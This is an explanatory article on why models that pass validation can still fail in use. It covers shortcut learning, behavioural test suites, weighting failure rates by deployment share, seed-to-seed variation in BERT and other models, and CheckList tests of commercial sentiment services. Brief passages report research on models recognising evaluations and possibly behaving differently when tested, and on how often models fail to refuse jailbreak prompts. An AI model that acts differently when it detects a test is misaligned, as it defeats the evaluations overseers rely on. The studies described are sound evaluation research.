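# Hidden failures in trained models: how behavioural tests find them, and whether test results predict errors in deployment

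## How a model can pass validation and still fail in use

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that sorts a hospital's chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, developers collect X-rays that doctors have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs match most of the labels. A good match is weak evidence that the model will work on new images, because it can memorise the ones it trained on. The developers therefore set aside a random sample of the labelled X-rays before training and later count how many the finished model gets right. This check, called held-out validation, measures a model on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Language models, which produce text, go through similar checks, and their developers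 also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can use to score and compare models.

A model can do well in validation and still make errors in deployment, meaning its use by real users or in real systems. Some of these errors are random. Others are systematic and come from a failure mode, a kind of input or situation on which the model repeatedly goes wrong. Researchers write targeted tests to find failure modes before users do. Determining how far the results of those tests carry over to deployment is a separate and harder problem.

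### What a held-out score guarantees

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. If a model gets 95% of a large held-out set right, it will get about 95% of future inputs right, provided they come from the same source and in the same mix as the training data.

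A model can have a high overall score and still do badly on a slice, a subset of inputs that share some property, such as images from one make of scanner or sentences with a negation. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that overall performance "can fail to reflect that of smaller data slices". *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding such slices automatically, defines performance on a slice as degraded when the model's average score there is lower than its average elsewhere by more than a set margin. The right margin depends on the application. Small slices are also hard to assess because they contain few examples. Two errors on ten held-out images from one scanner, for instance, are weak evidence of how well the model handles that scanner's images.

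Validation can also miss a failure when the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, because the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in that data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places. It had used position, though it could also have classified the original pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more held-out pictures from the same source could not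 have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there. Chance in training can even determine which rule a model learns. This is part of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that score equally well in validation but behave differently elsewhere.

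Benchmarks for language models have comparable limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and performance in the real world. In one experiment it cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. The report infers that some harms surface only during deployment. The experiment may also suggest that some of these harms can be found earlier, since the researchers looked for these errors and found them before any deployment.

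### Testing a chosen behaviour

Software engineers have long tested programs without reading their code, a practice they call behavioural testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to models that process language, and kept the name. The tester picks a behaviour, states what the model should do on inputs that call for it, runs the model on them and calculates the failure rate, which is the share of cases that violate the expectation.

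For a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, one such behaviour is handling negation. The program should label "I didn't love the food" as negative, and a tester can turn that sentence into hundreds by swapping in other verbs and nouns. A test can also compare two outputs. If the tester changes the city in a complaint about a flight, the label should stay the same, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct label.

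A behavioural test checks what a model outputs on chosen inputs, and a test suite is a collection of these tests aimed at named behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues use the broader term "stress tests", which also covers splitting an existing test set by some feature and comparing the model's scores on each part, or collecting new test data under changed conditions, for example with a different instrument.

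Held-out validation examples come in whatever proportions the data had, whereas a behavioural test suite contains the cases its writers thought to include. They can write a thousand cases to test something that appears only ten times in a held-out set. The suite's overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix they chose.

### From failure rates to errors in use

To get from test results to deployment, one has to divide the inputs into kinds and ask how common each kind is. The failure rate in use is then a sum over the kinds:

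$$R = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

Here *p* is a kind's share of the traffic, *f* is the model's failure rate on that kind, and the shares add up to one. The deployment distribution is the full set of kinds and their shares. The idea is old in software engineering. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to develop an "operational profile", a quantitative description of how a system will be used, and how to use it to direct testing and development effort. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes the same sum for AI benchmarks, with the model's score in each domain weighted by that domain's share in the usage logs.

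A hypothetical program is meant to send a company's incoming emails to the right department. Most emails are ordinary, but a few contain several requests, and the program often misroutes those. A few others contain only a scanned letter, and the program misroutes all of them because it reads only typed text.

| Kind of email | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Adds to error in use | Adds to error on a suite of equal thirds |
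|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Several requests | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Scanned letter only | 1% | 100% | 1.0 point | 33.3 points |
| Total | 100% | | 4.3% | 41% |

So the program misroutes about 4.3% of real emails and 41% of those in a test suite with equal numbers of each kind. Both figures are correct, but the larger one applies to a mix of email that no company receives.

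Held-out validation can measure a program's overall error rate accurately without showing which kinds of input cause the errors. In a random sample of 1,000 past emails, the program will make roughly 43 errors, ten of them on scanned letters, but a developer who looks only at the score sees 95.7% accuracy. A second program that fails on 4.3% of every kind of email would get the same score. Then the company releases a phone app that lets customers send in scanned letters, which grow to 10% of traffic while ordinary emails fall to 88%. The first program's error rate rises to 13%, although the program has not changed, while the second's stays at 4.3%. Validation on the old email could not distinguish the two programs, but testing them on a handful of scanned letters would have done so quickly.

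### Wrong shares and unrealistic inputs

A suite has its own share *q* for each kind, and its own failure rate *g*, which may differ from *f* because the tester's inputs may differ from what users send. A little algebra splits the gap between the suite's overall rate and the true one into two parts:

$$\sum_k q_k g_k - \sum_k p_k f_k = \sum_k (q_k - p_k) f_k + \sum_k q_k (g_k - f_k)$$

The first sum on the right is the error from wrong shares. The second is the error from test inputs that do not resemble real inputs of the same kind.

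When a test set has the wrong share of each kind of input, the result is often easy to correct. If the testers publish the error rate for each kind (3%, 20% and 100% in the example), anyone who knows each kind's share of the traffic can use those shares to calculate the overall error rate in use, 4.3%. They can't calculate it from the 41% average alone.

Equal shares can also make a model look better than it is. They made it look worse with the emails because the worst kind was rare. Gans describes the opposite case with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the long ones being the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, if a model's weak areas are also the large ones, a benchmark that counts each area once will understate its errors.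 In the baseline version of Gans's model, the average error in use is twice what such a benchmark indicates. That factor depends on the assumptions that the model's knowledge is scattered at random over the space of tasks and that users' tasks fall evenly across it, though real users' tasks may well cluster where a model is strong.

Reweighting cannot help when the test suite contains no examples of one kind of input. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which sorts benchmark questions by how hard they are, distinguishes this "coverage gap" from the "measure mismatch" of wrong weights. The distinction is useful however inputs are sorted. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes an extreme case in which all of a model's failures belong to one kind of input, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the traffic.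 The model can pass the entire test and then fail nearly every user. A clean result therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester adds an assumption about how the mix of inputs in the test relates to the mix in use.

Unrealistic test inputs are harder to notice. Suppose the tester of the email program knows the traffic shares exactly but writes ordinary emails that are tidier than the ones customers write. The program misroutes 1% of these but would misroute 3% of real ordinary emails. The weighted estimate is then 2.4%, a bit more than half the true figure. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, so somebody has to compare the test inputs with real ones.

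Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, because they imitate people with bad intentions, while the real queries were ordinary conversations. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. Different wording also doesn't necessarily mean a different failure rate.

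*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether prompts resemble deployment. The probe classed 14.8% of a set of test prompts as deployment-like. This rose to 26.4% after targeted rewriting, but only to 15.1% after random changes to the sentences. Targeted rewriting can evidently make prompts more realistic, although the probe still classed most of them as test-like. Realism matters more for models with evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise tests, because they may behave differently when they recognise one.

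### Detection, prediction and repair

How a tester should respond depends on the purpose of the test. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two goals of software testing. Debug testing looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, while operational testing aims to build confidence that the program is reliable. Selecting test cases at random from the operational profile is essential for operational testing, but debug testing tends to skip this step.

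The same division gives two questions about trained models. The detection question is whether the tests find failures that occur in use, and the prediction question is whether failure rates in the tests predict failure rates in use. A further question, about repair, is whether fixing the failures found in the tests also fixes behaviour in use.

The email suite with equal thirds is excellent at detecting the failure. With 300 emails, it includes 100 scanned letters, and the program misroutes all of them, which nobody could overlook. The share of each kind of email hardly matters for detection, as long as the failing kind occurs in traffic and the tester thought to include it. But the suite's 41% error rate is useless as a prediction of the error rate in use. It doesn't even rank programs correctly, since the second program, which fails evenly, would have an error rate of 4.3% on the same suite,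 although the two make equally many mistakes on the original traffic.

A random sample of 300 real emails, by contrast, gives a fair but rough estimate of the overall error rate. But it will contain only about three scanned letters on average, so a reader could attribute any errors on them to chance, and about one such sample in twenty will contain none.

Fixing the failures that tests find may not make a model more reliable in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, judge a testing method by how reliable the software is once programmers have eliminated every failure the tests found. A method that finds many defects can therefore do worse than one that finds few, if those few affect more of the traffic. Suppose the developers retrain the email program until it handles every scanned letter, but the retraining raises its failure rate on ordinary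 emails from 3% to 4.1%. The failure rate on the test suite falls from 41% to 8%, while the error rate in use rises from 4.3% to 4.4%. If scanned letters had already grown to a tenth of the traffic, the same repair would have cut the error rate in use from 13% to 4%.

That calculation assumes the retrained program can read the letters customers send, not just those in the suite. According to Kaur, a test result supports conclusions about deployment only if passing is evidence of a property that extends beyond the test cases, rather than of "having learned to pass". A program that has learned to rely on the typeface of the tester's hundred letters will get a perfect score on them and still lose letters from customers.

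## Identically trained models that validation cannot tell apart

When developers train a model twice with the same data, code and settings, they usually get two different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. The resulting models often have almost the same validation score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained one model 100 times to measure how much the results can differ on other inputs.

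### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It is first pretrained on a large body of general text, which gives it a broad command of language, and then fine-tuned for a much shorter time on labelled examples, which adapts it to one task. McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT and fine-tuned it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

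All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, used here as held-out data. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 sentence pairs, and 526 pairs were mislabelled by all 100. These results would have given a developer no reason to prefer one model to another.

In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first tends to follow from it. A model can exploit this by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap. HANS, a test set McCoy and other colleagues had published earlier in 2019, includes pairs on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. A model that relies entirely on overlap gets every such pair wrong. Guessing would get about half of them right, because HANS has only two possible answers, that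 the second sentence follows or that it doesn't.

On these subject-object swaps, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. HANS has four other kinds of pair in which all the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow:

| What the first sentence contains | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object that the second sentence swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
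| A prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb ("the senators were helped by") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The mean scores are all below chance, so the typical copy depended on word overlap to some degree, and even the best copies were far from reliable. But someone who tested only one copy on prepositional phrases could have reported 4% or 76%, and might have attributed either score to BERT in general.

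Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, later compared the layers of the ten copies that did best on the overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. They attached the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and ran the combined model on MNLI. Combinations within either group worked about as well as the originals. Combinations across the groups lost accuracy, but only when the join was in roughly the last quarter of the network, so the copies had apparently processed sentences in much the same way until near the end. Although this test used only ordinary MNLI pairs, it revealed a difference between the groups that the copies' own MNLI scores did not show.

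### Underspecification and conflicts in the data

D'Amour and colleagues treat results like these as a symptom of underspecification. In their account, a training procedure looks for a model *f* with a low expected penalty on data from the training source *P*:

$$L_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here ℓ is the penalty for outputting *f(x)* when the right answer is *y*. The procedure is underspecified if many different models come close to the minimum. Held-out validation cannot distinguish these models because it estimates the same quantity that is being minimised.

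One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.25 per day, a β of 0.5 with an infectious period of 4 days fits the data, and so does a β of 0.3 with a period of 20 days. The share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% with the first pair of values and about 53% with the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which pair is correct. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program happened to start its search.

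Underspecification is different from a conflict in the data between scoring well in validation and working well in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a model needed the ink to get the best possible validation score. In deployment, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any ink is drawn. Retraining such a classifier with new seeds should produce the same defect each time.

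The distinction affects how to repair the model. If the data contain a conflict, a model that behaves well in use has to give up some validation accuracy, and the developers probably need different data. If the procedure is underspecified, a well-behaved model may exist with the same validation score, but nothing in the procedure favours it. Retraining a few times with different seeds helps to tell the two apart, because a failure that appears with only some seeds indicates underspecification. A failure in every copy, like the one on passives, is harder to interpret, because the shortcut may raise accuracy on the data or the procedure may favour it every time.

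Changing the seed also produces only some of the models that would pass validation. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models side by side and penalised them for responding to the same features of the input. On a task that involved answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation images but relied on different parts of the picture. They conclude that developers cannot tell from validation scores which model will do best on other kinds of data unless they add an assumption, such as that a label refers to an object's shape and not its background.

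### Stress tests on cameras, skin types and occupations

D'Amour and colleagues sort their stress tests into three kinds. Stratified tests compare subsets of an existing test set, shifted tests use new data from changed conditions, and contrastive tests alter one thing about an input and check how the output changes.

Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values. The researchers measured each copy's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training than on 3,712 standard test images. Such models could help clinics that have too few specialists, but those clinics may use cameras that were not represented in training.

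A small set of images adds random variation, so the researchers compared the two spreads with a statistical test that accounted for the uncertainty in each. The result (z = 2.47, p = 0.007) makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation, although it rests on ten models and one new camera type.

They also checked calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk would probably refer more patients with one copy than with the other.

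The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy varied more between copies on types II and IV than on the test set as a whole. To see how much of this was due to small samples, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random and recalculated the spread. The variation on type II was consistent with chance (437 images, p = 0.29), but the variation on type IV was less so (798 images, p = 0.03). They call the analysis exploratory. They tested four skin types, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance. The result is therefore only a reason to check each new copy's accuracy by skin type.

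The researchers ran a contrastive test on gender and occupation. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. The test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and recorded the difference between the two similarity scores. The researchers then correlated this difference with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A strong correlation suggests that the model relies on gender stereotypes.

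These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and were largely unrelated to how well a model did the task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed changed the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. The results also mean that a model can do these tasks well without relying heavily on stereotypes.

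A repeat of the HANS experiment used the same five pretrained BERTs. MNLI scores again fell within one percentage point of each other, and their rank correlation with HANS scores was only 0.07. MNLI scores predicted some other abilities better. For example, their correlation with scores on a test with spelling errors was about 0.4. Results on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

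### Why each trained model needs its own test

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints". A checkpoint is one saved version of a trained model. In the earlier formula for errors in use, the failure rates *f* for each kind of input therefore describe one trained model, not the recipe that produced it. The two email programs with equal validation scores, one of which misroutes every scanned letter, could in principle come from the same recipe run with different random seeds.

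Suppose a company runs a behavioural test suite on its model, finds the results acceptable and then retrains the model every month on fresh data. Even if the validation score stays the same, the original suite results describe a model the company no longer uses, so it has to run the suite again after every retraining. An average over many seeds would estimate the result of a typical run, but it predicts any particular run poorly when results vary as widely as they did on the subject-object swaps.

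Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell whether a new training recipe is better. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model whose released version failed 38 times on a behavioural test called the identity gate. Its developers then trained three models with a new recipe, changing only the seed, and counted 46, 30 and 59 failures. If they had trained only one, the seed would have determined whether the new recipe looked better or worse than the old one.

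Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, had the same difficulty with a much larger model, which they were fine-tuning to reason in Greek. They had compared several training recipes before they thought to run one of them three times. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider gap than any they had found between recipes. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes in nine cases out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

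$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 percentage points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. Since they estimated σ from three runs, the figures are only a rough guide.

Developers can also train several copies and deploy the one that does best on the stress tests. On HANS, choosing the best of 100 copies could raise accuracy on subject-object swaps to 66%, but none scored above 4% on passives. Developers also can't rely on a seed that works well on one task to work well on the next. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds across a range of language tasks and found none that was consistently better.

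Ruling out the unwanted shortcut directly may be more effective. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They found that its predictions depended partly on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered, and that the strength of this dependence varied with the seed. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time of day from the model's inputs and retrained it, and its validation performance did not fall.

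### Larger and newer models

McCoy and colleagues used a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Today's language models are far larger and have trained on far more text, so they might learn the intended rule whatever the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues tested a version of this objection on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already been trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on artificially corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

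| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard validation | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger model, BiT, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies still differed from one another. Compared with ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between copies was smaller on pixelated images and larger on images with altered contrast. The larger spread may be partly an artefact, because ResNet-50 got so few of the altered-contrast images right that its copies had little room to differ. BiT's copies varied up to 19 times as much on corrupted images as on standard ones. Any two of them disagreed on 6% of standard images and 25% of ObjectNet images,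 compared with 16% and 51% for ResNet-50, so scale reduced disagreement by at least half. All the BiT copies shared one pretraining run, so the experiment did not test how different pretraining runs would affect the results.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the objection. The researchers took two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their top layers at random and trained them further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each model. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some of the smaller model's copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and the rest scored close to zero. The larger model's copies all learned the format.

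But the larger model's copies split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions, so scale had lowered the number of questions at which chance decides the outcome. If this holds more widely, copies of a larger model will be dependable on skills that varied between copies of smaller models, but will still differ on skills that their training data is barely enough to teach. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to the point in training when a model learns particular attention patterns, the ways it connects one part of a text to another.

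Models with similar average accuracy can also differ considerably in their individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But models of the same size agreed on individual questions at a level of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

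Models that differ only in their random seed can also differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on harmless question-and-answer data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73% of the requests when trained with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap probably comes from randomness in how the models generate answers. Fine-tuning on these datasets made every model more compliant than the original, whatever the seed.

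The Greek reasoning model is closer to current practice, with about 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion at a time. Every prompt asked it to put its answer on a final line in a set format. The three copies left that line out in 10%, 41% and 3% of cases. The copy that omitted it most often also had the lowest score, so ordinary validation would have revealed a problem. The other two had nearly identical scores, 76.2% and 76.4%, yet one left out the line about three times as often as the other. That difference would affect a program that reads the answer from that line. All three copies reasoned in Greek, which was the aim of the fine-tuning.

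Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effects of pretraining and later training. They took models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training.

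Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. A list of prompts that one model fails on therefore predicts the next model's failures less reliably if the developers have repeated the pretraining, even on the same data.

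The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. Knowing the pretraining data therefore helps more in predicting how often a model will fail than in predicting which prompts it will fail on.

The near-perfect correlation within a pretraining run seems to contradict the BERT experiment, in which copies of one pretrained model ended up behaving very differently. The later training may explain the difference. The safety training included adversarial prompts, so it directly taught the models how to respond to them, whereas training on MNLI apparently did little to discourage the word-overlap shortcut. Developers who repeat only the last stage of training may therefore find that many of their earlier test results still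 hold, especially for behaviour that this stage directly trains, but they would have to rerun the tests to find out.

None of these experiments repeated the pretraining of a language model with more than about a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset only the top layers of existing models because repeating the full training many times would have cost too much, and the largest models cost even more to train. It is still an open question how much the largest models' failures would differ between pretraining runs.

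## CheckList tests of commercial sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell it as an online service, which businesses can use to follow what people write about them on social media. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the three services with CheckList, their method and free software for behavioural testing. The companies regularly tested these mature products and used customers' feedback to improve them, but the products still failed on some very simple sentences.

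### From a template to a failure rate

A tester using CheckList starts with an empty table. Each row is a capability, a general language skill such as handling negation, knowing common words, following the order of events or coping with typos. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and encourage testers to add their own. Each column is one of three types of test, and the tester tries to think of tests for as many cells as possible.

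A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known right answers. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label the same, such as replacing the city in the earlier flight complaint. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the tweet more positive, so the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Testers can run invariance and directional tests on real, unlabelled text.

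For a minimum functionality test of negation, a tester might turn the sentence "The food is not poor" into a template with three slots: a thing, a negated verb and a negative adjective. The software then combines ten things (food, seat, crew and so on), five verb forms (is not, isn't, was not and so on) and ten adjectives into 500 sentences. It can also suggest words for a slot, using a language model that predicts missing words, and the tester keeps the suitable ones.

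The expected label for all 500 sentences is "positive or neutral", because someone who calls the food "not poor" may only mean that it was acceptable. The tester sends the sentences to the service and counts the wrong labels. A service that labels 271 of them negative has a failure rate of 54.2%, which was Google's rate on Ribeiro and colleagues' own test of such sentences.

### Results for the three services

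Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training. They had fine-tuned both on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The table gives failure rates in per cent for some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
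| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words after the negation | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Changed place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
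| Changed personal name | "Sharon" becomes "Erin" | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Added web address or user name | A random link at the end | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

All three services failed almost every time when the negation came at the end of the sentence. Their results on other tests differed widely. For example, adding an insult often raised Google's sentiment score but almost never raised Microsoft's. The two research models did better than the services on nearly every test that did not require a neutral label, even though they were trained on film reviews and the services' makers listed social media as a use.

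These rates cannot be used to estimate how often the services were wrong, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates. They repeated the tests in April 2020 and got similar results, but the figures describe only the services of that period.

The tests that changed names or added text used real tweets to airlines, so the inputs were realistic apart from the change. If a tweet's label changes when "Cuba" is replaced with "Canada", at least one of the two labels must be wrong, although the test can't show which.

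The services did pass some tests. All three services labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, whereas BERT labelled them negative whenever they described the person as black, gay, lesbian or atheist. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the commercial models "are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### Bugs that developers had missed

The team behind Microsoft's service already had its own test sets, including one for negation, and added new examples after each round of bug fixes. In a session of about five hours, Ribeiro and colleagues explained the method to the team but did not show their existing tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some of the tests were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as sentiment in run-together hashtags ("#IHateYou") and negation without a negative word ("I wish it was good").

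The team found many bugs it had not known about, planned to fix them in the next version and asked for the software. This is good evidence that CheckList can find failures that ordinary testing misses, but weaker evidence that those failures affected customers, because nobody counted how often customers' texts triggered them.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 18 people from industry and universities who knew the field. Each spent two hours testing a BERT model that judges whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template software.

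| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities, which takes almost no effort to provide. The templates greatly increased the number of examples but added less than one bug per person. They may still have helped, because some people in the other two groups tested the right idea with too few examples to expose a failure. With only six people in each group, the small difference between the second and third groups could easily be due to chance.

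The participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and another person who rated them separately gave nearly identical results overall. All of them judged how bad a failure looked, without data on how many pairs of questions on Quora would trigger it.

### Accurate on negation but failing negation tests

BERT failed on 84.8% of CheckList's test sentences with a negation at the end, but a developer who checked its accuracy on negated sentences in the SST-2 validation set would have seen no particular problem. About 18% of the sentences in that set contain a negation. BERT was 91.5% accurate on those and 92.7% accurate on the whole set, while RoBERTa was 93.9% and 94.8% accurate.

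Ribeiro and colleagues infer that the tests isolate a skill that validation does not measure well. A model can label some sentences that contain a negation correctly without handling the negation. In a review that calls a film "not funny, just slow and tedious", for example, it can ignore "not" and still choose the right label because of "slow" and "tedious". The template removes such clues, so a model that cannot handle the negation gets the sentence wrong.

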